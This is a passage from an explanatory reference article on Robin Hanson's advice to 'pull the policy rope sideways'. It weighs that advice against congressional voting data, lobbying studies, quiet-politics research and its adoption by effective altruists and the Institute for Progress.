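# Robin Hanson's policy tug-of-war: the argument for pulling the rope sideways

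## What did Hanson argue, and what does the argument assume?

Hanson compares political debate to a tug-of-war. Two teams pull on a rope, and most of their effort cancels out. One more person at either end makes little difference, but someone who pulls the rope sideways may move it quite easily. He therefore advises people who want to change public policy to leave alone the questions the parties already fight over, such as whether taxes should go up or down, and to push for changes on which neither side has a settled position.

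Robin Hanson compared policy debates to a tug-of-war in *Policy Tug-O-War*, a short post on his blog Overcoming Bias in May 2007. Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University, best known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He returned to the idea in 2019, proposing it as a remedy for political polarisation.

### A very large space and a few ropes

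Hanson begins with what he calls the space of all policies. The status quo is one point in this space, and each thing a government could change, such as the length of a patent or the number of ships in the navy, is a dimension along which the point could move. He puts the number of dimensions at thousands or millions. To a first approximation, policy insight means learning which directions from the status quo lead to better outcomes and which lead to worse ones. Some dimensions matter more than others, either because change along them is easier to bring about or because each step does more good or harm, but he thinks a great many of them matter.

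Political debate uses very few dimensions. Hanson lists the abortion rate, the overall tax rate, more or less regulation, racial equality, and being for or against the United States. A contested axis is a dimension like these, on which two organised sides already pull in opposite directions. Contested axes usually also have high salience, meaning that the public, the press and party leaders pay them a lot of attention.

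His evidence for the small number of dimensions comes from the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. As he reports it, they showed that one dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, with the members in two separate clumps, and that a second dimension explains most of the rest. In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) treated each legislator as a point and each vote as a pair of points, one for the outcome of a "yea" and one for the outcome of a "nay". In their model, legislators tend to vote for the nearer outcome. A computer searched for the positions that best fitted more than ten million individual choices made between 1789 and 1985. One dimension accounted for about 80% of those choices, and a second added about three percentage points. *NOMINATE and American Political History*, a later introduction to the method by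 Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, gives 83% for one dimension and 85% for two.

So Hanson's number is slightly high for a single dimension, and it is a share of votes placed on the correct side, which is a looser thing than variation explained. Neither slip does much damage to the use he makes of it. He needs only the fact that a politician's stance on one big question goes a long way towards predicting the rest, and Poole and Rosenthal do say this: knowing that a politician wants a higher minimum wage is enough to predict, fairly reliably, that politician's views on many seemingly unrelated issues. (How much the voting record shows about policy debate in general is open to dispute.)

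Hanson argues that the alignment of so many policy questions along one line reflects "more the nature of human coalition formation than the nature of policy". His argument depends on this claim. If the best patent law followed from the best overall tax rate, there would be little left to discover away from the contested axes. Hanson therefore has to assume that the best direction on most dimensions can't easily be predicted from the few big ones. He holds this view "with confidence", based on his own examination of many policy topics. This is one economist's judgment, and the voting data can't support it because they record how politicians line up, not which policies are good.

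Hanson then argues that most readers will project any position a writer takes onto the familiar political axes, asking whether the writer wants more taxes or opposes abortion. Academics do this as much as politicians and the public. Readers who cannot tell that a writer is on their side will suspect that he is on the other. Anyone who wants a comfortable place in the policy world, among people who are sure he is one of them, has to treat each new issue as another chance to argue for their side. Pulling the rope is in large part a show of loyalty, and people are rewarded for it whether or not the rope moves.

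A sideways pull is a push for a change that doesn't move policy along the contested axis. It differs from moderation, though the two are easy to confuse, because someone who proposes a tax rate halfway between the two parties' rates is still taking a position on the tax rate. It also differs from cross-partisan work, which means working with politicians of both parties on particular measures without joining either side, because those measures may or may not lie on a contested axis.

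### Reasons, conditions and an admitted cost

Hanson gives several reasons for pulling sideways, and some could hold even if others fail. One is that few people "will bother to resist such pulls", whereas he expects anyone pulling the main ropes to find it very hard to move them much. Political scientists would look here for counter-mobilisation, the extra effort one side makes in response to extra effort by the other. Hanson's claim about resistance is empirical, but he offers no evidence for it in the post.

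Hanson also thinks that because few people have considered a given sideways move, a person who goes looking has a much better chance of finding one that improves policy. This resembles what effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, call neglectedness, the idea that an extra person or dollar is likely to achieve more on a problem that receives fewer resources. Hanson's version is more about undiscovered ideas than about resources. Obscurity can also count against a proposal, because few people have looked for its flaws.

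Hanson thinks nobody should be confident that they have better information than others about which way to pull on contested issues. Many well-informed people have argued about whether taxes are too high, and they still disagree. Someone new to that argument needs a reason to think they see what half of those people have missed.

Hanson's advice applies only to people who actually want to improve policy, have "a secure enough position" to say what they like, and can find a relevant audience. A tenured professor may meet those conditions, while a junior aide to a senator, whose job depends on colleagues' trust, may not. Hanson concedes that even people who meet them will find it harder to gain support or attention if they pull sideways, and that others who cannot translate their proposals into a familiar position will suspect them of disloyalty. The economist Arnold Kling, replying on Econlib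 (2007) in the same month, thought Hanson underestimated these difficulties, since both sides will regard such a person as a freak.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader hoped that sideways tugging might scramble the coalitions and so open the way to "genuine improvement". Hanson asked why the sideways changes were not genuine improvements themselves. He therefore values them for their own sake, not as an indirect way of winning the main contest. He told another reader that the main dimension in the United States is now liberal against conservative, but that the dimensions differ between nations and periods. A proposal that is sideways to the main dimension this year may therefore lie along it in ten years.

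### Taxes, and a tax on height

Hanson's worked example is taxation. He holds constant the overall tax rate and the fraction that the rich pay, and considers how the composition of taxes might change. He asks whether governments should tax leisure as well as labour, whether they should tax height or beauty, and whether this year's taxes should depend on last year's income.

These restrictions are tight. Suppose a government raises $1,000 billion a year, $600 billion of it from the rich. A sideways reform must still raise $600 billion from the rich and $400 billion from everyone else. Some people's bills within each group may rise and others' fall, because the government is now taxing different things, but each group's total stays the same. People who want bigger government or higher taxes on the rich therefore gain nothing from such a reform. The only question left is whether the new mix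 of taxes does less damage, for example by discouraging work less.

The question about height was based on a real paper, *The Optimal Taxation of Height* by Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009). The paper starts from a standard problem in the economics of taxation. A government that wants to move money from people with high earning power to people with low earning power cannot observe earning power. It can tax income instead, but that discourages work. Taxing height partly avoids this problem, because taller people earn more on average and working less doesn't change a person's height. In the paper's sample of 1,738 white American men in their thirties, those over 72 inches earned an average of $17.28 an hour and those under 70 inches earned $14.84. Using such data in the usual model, which maximizes total welfare, Mankiw and Weinzierl found that a tall man with an income of $50,000 should pay about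 $4,500 more in tax than a short man with the same income. On average, tall men would pay 7.1% of their income in tax and men of medium height 3.8%, while short men would receive a transfer worth more than 13% of their income.

One of Hanson's commenters on Overcoming Bias thought the public reaction to Mankiw and Weinzierl's paper on taxing height was a good example of people getting confused when they can't tell which side someone is pulling for, but added that the paper seemed to fall squarely within the old debate over progressive and regressive taxes. The paper supports the second point. Its subtitle is "A Case Study of Utilitarian Income Redistribution". Mankiw and Weinzierl acknowledge that a height tax takes from some low-skilled tall people and gives to some high-skilled short ones, but they call it "on balance a redistributive tool" because tall people have higher incomes on average.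 In their model, the best tax that ignores height already gives short people a transfer of 5.7% of income, and taking height into account more than doubles that transfer.

Mankiw and Weinzierl's tax therefore keeps total revenue fixed, as Hanson requires, because the transfers sum to zero, but it does not hold fixed how much the better-off pay. A height tax could do both if it charged tall rich people more and short rich people less, did the same among everyone else, and left the $600 billion and the $400 billion unchanged. That tax would be a sideways pull, but it would give up the redistribution from high earners to low earners that their tax was meant to achieve. Mankiw and Weinzierl also calculated a height tax under a different restriction, that nobody be left worse off. They found it too small to be interesting, with an average charge of about $4 a year on men of medium height.

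Whether a proposal is sideways therefore depends on what its author holds fixed, not on its subject. A reader who suspects that a clever new tax really advances one side of the old dispute will sometimes be right.

### What the conclusion depends on

The following model is this reference's own illustration and does not appear in Hanson's posts. It compares pulls by three quantities. Confidence, *p*, is the probability that the direction of the pull is right. Stakes, *s*, is how much each unit of change matters. Movement, *m*, is how much change a given effort buys. If the direction is right, the pull does good worth *s* × *m*, and if it is wrong, the pull does the same amount of harm. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives *p* × *s* × *m* − (1 − *p*) × *s* × *m*, which simplifies to:

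**expected gain = (2*p* − 1) × *s* × *m***

At *p* = 0.5, a person has no idea which way to pull and does no good on average by pulling, however high the stakes. This is the simplest form of Hanson's point about the contested axes. Now suppose that someone is only slightly better than a coin toss on the contested axis, but the stakes there are ten times as high.

| | Confidence (*p*) | Stakes (*s*) | Movement (*m*) | Expected gain |
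|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested axis | 0.52 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Sideways pull | 0.7 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The sideways pull comes out 50 times better. The stakes on the contested axis would have to be 500 instead of 10 for a pull along it to do as well.

These numbers are invented and show only what the conclusion depends on, which is mostly movement. If the sideways pull produced no more change than the pull along the contested axis, with *m* at 0.001 for both, the two gains would be equal. If the puller were also no surer of the sideways direction, with *p* at 0.52 for both, the gain on the contested axis would be ten times larger. Someone who thinks the main political fight is hundreds of times more important than any tweak to the tax code can accept everything else Hanson believes and still reasonably pick a side.

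In the 2007 post, Hanson says that sideways pulls meet little resistance, which raises *m* in the model, but also that they have difficulty gaining support or attention, which lowers it. His advice is good only if the lack of opponents matters more than the lack of allies.

### The 2019 restatement

Twelve years later, in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave the advice a second purpose, reducing polarization. He opens with survey results on American partisans, including that just over 42% of the people in each party regard the other side as "downright evil". Pundits lament this in their columns, but Hanson thinks they could do better by changing what they argue for, because so much of their writing argues that a policy follows from values they share with their allies, so that only people with bad values could oppose it.

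Instead of pulling sideways, pundits could occasionally surprise their own side by pulling the opposite end of the rope. Hanson grants that this may help and that it shows independence of mind. But political values have many dimensions, so readers can take a surprising position as a decision to put some values above others, and therefore as an attempt to rearrange the coalitions. A conservative who supports higher taxes, for example, is still taking a side in the existing dispute over taxes. Such positions may weaken the dominant axis without making the conversation less political.

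A sideways pull avoids this, he argues, if the pundit chooses an area in which he has taken no side. For example, a pundit who has never said whether the country should spend more or less on its military could argue for more navy relative to army, and insist that he is not covertly trying to make the military larger or smaller. He is most credible if he continues to take no position on total spending. It also helps if he doesn't come from a navy family, which would value the navy for its own sake. This is stricter than the 2007 post, which required the proposal to be sideways but set no condition on the proposer's record.

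Hanson admits that such arguments appeal to a value, efficiency. The case for ships over soldiers is that they deter or win wars at lower cost. But everyone likes cost-effectiveness, other things being equal, and coalitions rarely want to embrace blatantly wasteful positions, so he expects debate in those terms to be less polarised. That seems right for the navy and the army, but it is less convincing for some of his other examples, which include replacing prison with fines, torture or exile, and replacing affirmative action with cash reparations for past racism. Many people who object to torture would still object if it saved money. The height tax has the same difficulty. Mankiw and Weinzierl report that most people recoil from it or laugh at it, and one explanation they consider is that it violates the principle that a tax system should treat equals equally.

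In 2019 Hanson is also more open about the hostility that pulling sideways provokes. He writes that it will "frustrate and infuriate loyalists", who will be tempted to accuse the puller of secretly promoting the enemy's positions. This is compatible with his earlier claim that few will resist, which he quotes again, if we distinguish opposing a proposal from punishing the person who makes it. He considers the punishment worth enduring. Where observers respect the puller, loyalists who attack him suffer for it too, which discourages people from turning everything into politics.

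Hanson observes that most pundits already know they could take sideways positions, but few seem to try. If many did, he would expect frequent complaints that readers had read a larger political stance into an argument that was only about cost-effectiveness, and he rarely hears any. His main hope is that pundits will start showing off about tugging sideways, and that an audience tired of polarisation will reward them. His 2007 advice was for those who could find a relevant audience. In 2019 he is no longer sure that there is much of one, and he ends by asking his readers whether there is.

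## Do sideways pulls really meet less resistance?

*Pulling the Rope Sideways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a group of Hanson's readers tested his image with a real rope and two teams of six. One team seemed slightly stronger, but neither gave way for the first five or ten seconds. A thirteenth person then pulled the middle of the rope in the weaker team's favour, which seemed enough to tip the contest. When the thirteenth person pulled sideways instead, the rope bent a little and the teams stayed where they were. The testers joked afterwards that perhaps they should just pick a side.

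The physics is simple. Suppose each team pulls with a force *T* and the newcomer pulls the middle at right angles with a force *F*. The rope bends until the sideways parts of the two teams' pulls balance the newcomer's:

**2*T* sin *θ* = *F***

Here *θ* is the angle by which each half of the rope bends. If each team pulls with 3,000 newtons and the newcomer pulls sideways with 500, sin *θ* is 500/6,000 and the rope bends about 5 degrees. With ten metres of rope between the teams, the middle moves about 40 centimetres and stops. Each member of a team feels a sideways tug of about 40 newtons, which ordinary shoes can resist. If the newcomer instead joins a team, that team pulls with 3,500 newtons against 3,000, and the imbalance lasts as long as everyone keeps pulling.

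A sideways pull does work on a stuck car. The driver ties a rope tightly between the car and a tree, then pulls sideways on the middle. Because the tree doesn't move, a 500-newton pull puts nearly 2,900 newtons on the car when each half of the rope is 5 degrees from its original line.

None of this refutes Hanson, whose claim is about how people react. In politics, a new recruit on one side gives the other side a reason to find its own, while nobody is watching for people who pull sideways. If so, effort along a contested axis should provoke counter-mobilisation, and effort elsewhere mostly shouldn't.

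### What lobbyists run into

The best evidence comes from political scientists who were not writing about Hanson. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, wanted to study lobbying without picking only the famous fights. They drew organisations at random from the reports that American lobbyists must file, with the most active ones likeliest to come up, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to what Medicare pays for a Pap smear. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years. (The figures given here are from their 2008 manuscript.)

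The first prediction fits the evidence well. Baumgartner and colleagues added up the resources on each side of an issue, including lobbyists, spending, campaign contributions and members. The more resources one side had, the more the other tended to have, with a correlation of 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 where it changed. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns got its way 47% of the time. These correlations don't prove that one side was reacting to the other, since an important issue will attract money from both sides. Still, someone who adds effort to one side of an issue should expect to find a similar amount on the other side.

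The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. The study's closest match to a sideways pull is an issue on which the researchers found little or no sign of disagreement between the parties. On 32 of the 44 such issues (73%), advocates faced at least one other organised group with different aims, compared with 91% of issues with some partisan conflict. Resistance is therefore less common away from the contested axis, but still normal. When the government proposed licences for low-power FM radio stations, for instance, the National Religious Broadcasters fought the plan and several other religious organisations supported it.

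Advocates who had no opponents did not usually succeed either. In the whole sample, 17 issues had only one side, and Baumgartner and colleagues write that "the lack of counter-mobilization is a good predictor of failure". Nobody opposed the Pentagon's plan to upgrade its Chinook helicopters, but it got no money during the study because the Pentagon and Congress both had higher priorities. A trade association that wanted businesses to be able to write off computers faster told the researchers that it had no real opponents but couldn't get members of Congress to pay attention.

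Baumgartner and colleagues think potential opponents often hold back because they see that a proposal is going nowhere: "Why waste scarce resources mobilizing to fight a scarecrow?" We therefore can't conclude that opposition helps a proposal. If the proposal starts to move, opponents still have time to organise, because Congress is slow. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because someone who picks a policy that nobody is defending may still meet resistance after starting to pull.

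The same study's findings on policy change fit Hanson's argument better. Most attempts at change failed. After four years, policy was the same on 58 of the 98 issues. The table shows how the results varied with partisanship. Its fourth row is a new calculation from the study's averages, which divides all the speeches and statements members made on the floor of Congress by the number of issues on which policy changed.

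| | Strongly partisan | Somewhat partisan | Nonpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of issues | 23 | 31 | 44 |
| Policy changed within four years | 39% | 29% | 50% |
| Average floor statements per issue | 45.7 | 25.8 | 13.6 |
| Floor statements per issue changed | 117 | 89 | 27 |
| Continuing issues affected by the 2000 presidential election | 43% | 25% | 3% |

The differences in how often policy changed are too small to rule out chance. But policy changed at least as often on nonpartisan issues as on strongly partisan ones, and the nonpartisan issues took up much less of Congress's time. Measured by floor statements, strongly partisan issues took up about four times as much time per policy change. Using bills or hearings instead gives a ratio between about two and a half and six.

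This measure is crude because it counts what legislators did, not what lobbyists did, and doesn't capture how much each change mattered. It is also an average, while someone deciding where to pull wants to know what one more person would achieve. On a contested axis, one more person could achieve much less than the average if the other side matches every addition. So the evidence favours Hanson's view that sideways pulls move policy more, but the factor of four is much smaller than the factor of fifty in the invented example above. Someone who thinks the main fight matters ten times as much would need another reason to leave it.

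The last row of the table gives some support to his pessimism about the main ropes. When strongly partisan policies changed, it was often because George W. Bush had replaced Bill Clinton. For example, Clinton vetoed a bill to repeal the federal estate tax, and Bush signed a phase-out the next year. One more lobbyist on either side would probably have made little difference to that outcome, though someone who helped win the election might have made a large one.

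An ally in the executive branch also seems to matter more than the absence of enemies. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, groups defending an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Opposition from other interest groups had no clear effect. This suggests that a sideways puller's main problem is finding someone in government willing to make the effort.

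Obscurity doesn't keep party politics out either. Clinical social workers lost some of their Medicare payments in the late 1990s, partly because Congress had relied on an outdated list of medical providers. They expected a quick correction, and no one actively opposed them. But Republicans controlled Congress, and an advocate explained that this was "not a Republican issue", since social workers were liberal and had no history of giving Republicans money. The correction faced other obstacles too, including its cost. Democrats on a House committee decided to block any bill on postal reform, an even duller subject, to deny the committee's Republican chairman a success.

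### Low attention, and who gains from it

In 2021, the journalist Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon built a theory on this kind of resistance, which they called "Secret Congress", in Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring. Unlike Baumgartner and colleagues, they cite Hanson, and they think their theory supports him. They argue that when the public is watching a bill, members of the minority party know that passing it will help the president, and their own primary voters may punish them for cooperating. When hardly anyone is watching, a vote for the bill doesn't count as a win for the other side, and members can bargain over its contents.

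Their examples are substantial. Between 2015 and 2020 Congress passed a rewrite of federal school policy, $305 billion of infrastructure spending over five years, tougher rules on shell companies and $35 billion for clean energy research, all with large majorities from both parties and little publicity. They advise people who want a law to brief congressional staff and help interested members with the work, and to avoid campaigns that make the issue look partisan. A president who cares about a bill may do best to stay away from it. (This fits uneasily with the 88% and 29% above. An administration can of course push without making speeches.)

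The obvious objection is that bipartisan agreement may cause low publicity, rather than the other way around. *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, argues that journalists ignore bills both parties already like because they produce no drama. A week of front-page coverage probably wouldn't have turned water pipes into a partisan cause. The article also points to the 2021 infrastructure law, which passed the Senate with votes from both parties after months of publicity. Bazelon and Yglesias had listed gun control among the issues on which Congress was deadlocked, but members of both parties later voted for a law on gun violence under the same president.

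The lobbying data don't suggest that secrecy helps either. Baumgartner and colleagues found change on 31% of low-salience issues, 34% of moderate-salience issues and 56% of high-salience issues. Chance could explain the pattern, and some issues may have drawn attention because they were about to move. Congress has also become more polarised since 2002, so secrecy may be more useful now than it was then. A pull can also be sideways on a subject that everybody is discussing.

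Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, agrees that much policy gets made while the public isn't looking, but is much less positive about it. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on hostile takeovers, which decide whether an outsider can buy a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules bore most voters, so political parties largely stay away and organised managers write them. The managers' advantage comes less from campaign donations than from lobbying skill and legislators' willingness to defer to them. He summarises the finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), a chapter of the same book: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

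A Dutch case shows how this can look from outside. According to a review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), a committee dominated by managers seemed to have failed, but the managers achieved their main aim of keeping their companies' takeover defences.

For Hanson, this means that an organised interest may already be holding the rope on a dimension where the parties are absent. The resistance to a sideways pull depends on whether that interest likes the direction. A proposal that suits it may go through almost unnoticed, but one that hurts it will meet experts with good access to the people in charge, and the reformer can't easily call for help. Culpepper (2021) explains in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that groups with less money can win when they attract public attention, usually through the press. But public attention also brings in the parties. A reformer may therefore lose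 to the insiders by staying quiet, or end up on a contested axis by seeking attention.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that richer businesses were barely more likely than others to get what they wanted, with correlations of 0.08 at most, which seems to contradict Culpepper. I think most of the conflict disappears once we consider that existing policy already includes what businesses won earlier. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans. At the time, banks made the loans and collected the fees while the government guaranteed repayment. The banks had won that arrangement years earlier and only needed it to stay in place. A reformer could have proposed a different way of lending the same money to the same students, which is as sideways as anything Hanson suggests, but the banks would have opposed it immediately.

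More recent research mostly finds that quiet politics persists. Culpepper's 2021 article reviews studies showing that governments in Ireland and Hungary kept up their informal bargains with multinational companies through years of political upheaval, and that Danish trade unions used the same quiet methods as employers. But populist parties have made deference to experts harder to rely on, and Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. Morgan and Ibsen, introducing the collection in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, add that salience is created by people, not fixed by the subject. Someone who pulls sideways on a quiet issue therefore can't be sure it will stay quiet.

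### Why votes line up when issues don't

This bears on the voting records Hanson used as the basis for his picture of a few ropes. One of his first commenters on Overcoming Bias complained that sorting votes into left and right explains nothing, because it identifies no cause. There are at least two possible causes. Legislators' opinions may really fall along a line, or party leaders may produce the line by choosing what comes to a vote and enforcing party discipline.

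Baumgartner and colleagues give good reasons to think that much of the partisan division in voting records comes from leaders' choices about what reaches a vote. Of their 98 issues, 47 never reached a recorded floor vote in either house. Nearly 80% of the strongly partisan issues reached one, compared with fewer than half of the nonpartisan ones. Of the 51 issues that did reach a vote, 24 did not set most Democrats against most Republicans. Researchers who study voting records usually leave out unanimous and nearly unanimous votes, which removes more of the agreement. Leaders also choose deliberately, as when Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, announced that he would not bring up any bill that most of his own party opposed, however many Democrats supported it.

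If legislators' opinions produce the line, that is a problem for Hanson's argument, because members will soon work out where a new proposal belongs on it and few proposals will stay sideways for long. If party leaders produce it, the large policy space he describes exists but doesn't show up in the votes. The second explanation suits his argument better, but it also means that leaders can keep sideways proposals from reaching a vote. They would rather not schedule a proposal that divides the majority party, so it can fail without anyone having argued against it.

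Another, simpler reason debates look one-dimensional is that once someone makes a specific proposal, people have to be for it or against it. Nearly every issue in the study was complicated, yet 55 of the 98 had exactly one side seeking change and one side defending the status quo. A sideways pull that makes progress is likely to divide people into supporters and opponents too, on a smaller scale.

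### The freak and the insider

Arnold Kling accepted that sideways pulls meet less resistance, but he worried that both sides will treat the puller as a freak. On Econlib he attributed this to a lack of "trust cues", the signs that reassure one side that a person belongs to it. The lobbying evidence makes his worry more serious, since what unopposed advocates lacked was usually someone in power who cared.

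Still, proposals often have supporters in both parties. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, 169 sides included at least one government official as a leading advocate, and 59% of those had officials from each party. Most of these officials were partisans whose colleagues already knew where they stood on abortion and taxes, so they could take up an unusual cause at little risk. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator with mental illness in his family, championed Medicare coverage for mental health treatment. Kling's objection therefore seems strongest against a commentator who wants to personally lead a sideways campaign, and weaker against one who passes a good idea to a senator.

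Another answer is to join a side and redirect it. One of Hanson's original commenters had expected him to recommend this, and the idea came up again when LessWrong readers discussed the rope test. Both teams brace against someone who grabs the middle of the rope, but if he stands at the back of one team and steps left, his teammates may step left too, to stay in line. If a city is arguing about whether to raise property taxes, for example, a person who joins the campaign for higher taxes could persuade it to put the whole increase on land rather than buildings. The campaigners would get a better-designed version of what they wanted, and they would have no reason to treat him as a stranger.

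American business groups did something similar with lawsuits. For years they asked Congress to cap the damages juries could award, but Democrats blocked the caps. In the 1990s they switched to a proposal to move large class actions from state to federal courts, which some Democrats could support. The new proposal met less resistance, but it became law only after Republicans won the White House and more seats in the Senate.

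A person who redirects a side gains its allies but also takes on its enemies. Opponents of higher taxes would fight the land tax, and so would the owners of empty lots. He also has to keep quiet when he thinks his side is wrong about the main question. And he departs somewhat from Hanson's advice, because his work also helps one team pull. The method suits people who already have a side and would be working for it anyway.

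Resistance to a sideways pull should be lowest when no organised group expects to lose much, few people are paying attention, and observers can't easily tell which party the proposal would help. In this study, a law on needle injuries in hospitals came close to meeting these conditions. Congress told regulators to write rules to reduce the injuries, and no member of either house voted against the law. New limits on sulphur in petrol were hard to place politically because environmentalists and carmakers both supported them, but refiners faced heavy costs and fought them. The social workers had no organised opponents and very little publicity, but their known politics still counted against them. The Chinook seems to have met all three conditions but still got no money.

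## Why did effective altruists adopt the idea, and should they stay out of partisan fights?

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited time and money, have worked mostly on reducing global poverty, animal suffering and the risk of human extinction. To choose between problems, they often ask how much a solution would matter, how tractable the problem is (how much progress is possible), and how neglected it is.

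Abortion and the overall tax rate are poor choices by this test because so many people already work on them. Hanson's advice was therefore likely to appeal to effective altruists.

### Crowds and opponents

Neglectedness concerns the resources people have already spent on a problem. Hanson's argument also depends on whether anyone will resist a policy change, and on how sure a person can be that the change is in the right direction.

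In a simple model from economics, each side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total spending. If two sides spend $50 million each and a donor gives one of them another $1 million, that side's chance rises from 50% to about 50.5%. If each side were already spending $500 million, the same gift would add only 0.05 percentage points, which is why effective altruists avoid crowded problems. But the gain in the smaller contest also falls to 0.05 points if the other side responds by raising another $900,000, and nobody could predict that response just from the amount already spent.

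Many people can therefore work on a problem without meeting opposition, as with research into childhood cancer. Work on a neglected problem can still be opposed. For example, hardly anyone might campaign against a particular tax break, but the companies it benefits would defend it. Effective altruists can account for such opposition by rating the problem as less tractable. A proposal to address a neglected problem can also be wrong.

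### Should the movement be officially apolitical?

In January 2019 Aidan O'Gara suggested on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that effective altruism make a virtue of not taking sides on controversial political issues. He was commenting on kbog's post *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism* (2019), which criticised a column inspired by effective altruism, partly for its political articles.

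O'Gara cited Hanson and used both of his main reasons. He argued that a person who picks a side is one of many and faces plenty of opposition, and that a goal half the country thinks is bad may well be bad. By contrast, he wrote, nobody would filibuster malaria nets. (A filibuster lets a minority of US senators block a bill by prolonging debate.) He also had a reason of his own. Effective altruism had become almost a third party for people who disliked the other two, and he feared that in ten years the average member would be a liberal first. Individuals would still be free to take sides.

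kbog replied that the movement should treat political questions like any others, by looking at the evidence, doing some modelling and taking sides. If the case for a political position became as strong as the case for the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, effective altruists should move towards it. He did want higher standards of evidence for politics, and extra care not to alienate people.

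Another commenter, John_Maxwell_IV, worried about how coalitions affect their members' thinking. Someone can argue that a lie is justified if it elects a politician who will pass a vital law. A group that accepts this reasoning will drive away the people with the best arguments against its views. He thought individuals could join coalitions without the whole movement adopting their habits.

The parable came up again in the comments on Dreyfus's *EA considerations regarding increasing political polarization* (2020). Dreyfus feared that causes such as AI safety and animal welfare could become partisan, as climate change had. One commenter saw no evidence that polarisation would affect effective altruism, since sensible people of any party would think its work good or at least neutral. Another replied that this sounded like saying effective altruists largely pull the rope sideways, in Hanson's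 sense. The second commenter also offered a counterargument, that evidence of polarisation harming the movement would appear only once the harm had started, when it would be much harder to stop, but was unsure which view was right.

### A think tank built to pull sideways

Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in Washington in January 2022. In their launch essay, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), they borrowed effective altruism's three-part test and cited the Secret Congress theory. They also used Hanson's image without naming him, writing that "a surprising amount can happen by focusing on pulling the rope sideways".

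They began with metascience (the study of how science works), high-skilled immigration, and biosecurity, which includes preventing pandemics. Metascience was attractive because hardly anyone objects to getting more discoveries from the same budget, and scientists reported spending 44% of their time on grant paperwork. In a podcast interview, the McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on progress in science funding, immigration, and biosecurity*, Stapp explained that biosecurity would have seemed intractable five years earlier because politicians get no credit for disasters that don't happen. Covid, he said, had created an opportunity to act. He also felt he had already met everyone in Washington who worked on biosecurity.

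Stapp would most have liked to add tax. He favoured a progressive consumption tax, which taxes people on what they spend, at higher rates for bigger spenders. This is close to Hanson's example of changing what governments tax without changing the totals. But Stapp noted that higher taxes on companies and high earners are popular, and he judged the subject intractable. His case for the reform also included the view that those higher taxes mostly do harm. That took a side in the existing dispute, so it would have been hard to persuade anyone that he was pulling sideways.

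The Institute for Progress's funders have included Open Philanthropy, Emergent Ventures, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Pablo's EA Forum wiki entry, *Institute for Progress*. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of effective altruist work, later recommended another $9.3 million over three years (*Institute for Progress General Support*, 2023). On its *Team* page, the institute lists several other foundations as funders and says it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments.

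In April 2026 Watney discussed this approach with Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another Washington think tank, in Schneider's *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)* (2026), an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk summarised the difference between the two groups as "IFP pulls the rope sideways, FAI builds a big tent on the right". FAI has in effect joined a team to steer it. Republicans have less reason to doubt its loyalty, but it can expect less attention when Democrats govern. The Institute for Progress has to earn trust from both parties, but can hope to keep working when power changes hands. The two groups aren't enemies, and Zachary Graves of FAI sits on the institute's board.

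The institute has kept some access under a Republican president. It reported in its *IFP Update* (2026) that the White House Council of Economic Advisers had cited its research. A citation is weak evidence of influence, but science funding provides a better example.

In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, Watney proposed that the government set up 20 independent research institutes called X-Labs. Each would get $10 million to $50 million a year from existing science budgets, so that a team could pursue a risky project without constantly applying for grants. In August 2025 he published another version with 25 labs. That December the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced "Tech Labs", with awards of the same size, according to Zhang's *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (2025). The NSF later renamed them X-Labs and announced up to $1.5 billion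 for them over ten years.

The name and the size of the awards suggest that Watney had some influence. The Federation of American Scientists has published an essay crediting his "sharp policy thinking", although the federation's Dan Correa sits on the institute's board. The essay also traces the model to an earlier group, Convergent Research, which had launched ten similar organisations with philanthropic money. The NSF thanked think tanks without naming any, and Watney told Zhang that the idea had been "bubbling up" for a while. He probably helped to shape the programme, but others did too.

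It is also smaller than his plan. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, enough for three to 15 labs at the announced award sizes. The NSF was still publishing research topics in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether the labs produce better science.

Watney's original proposal is sideways in Hanson's sense because it moves money within science budgets without changing their size. Its timing makes it a less clear example, because the Trump administration was in open conflict with several leading universities in 2025 and may have liked a plan to fund science outside them for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

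### Can immigration be pulled sideways?

Immigration is highly contested, but most of the fighting is over how many people come and what happens to those who come illegally. A government could keep the total fixed and change who is admitted. If it issues a million visas a year, for example, it could move 50,000 of them to a category that favours scientists.

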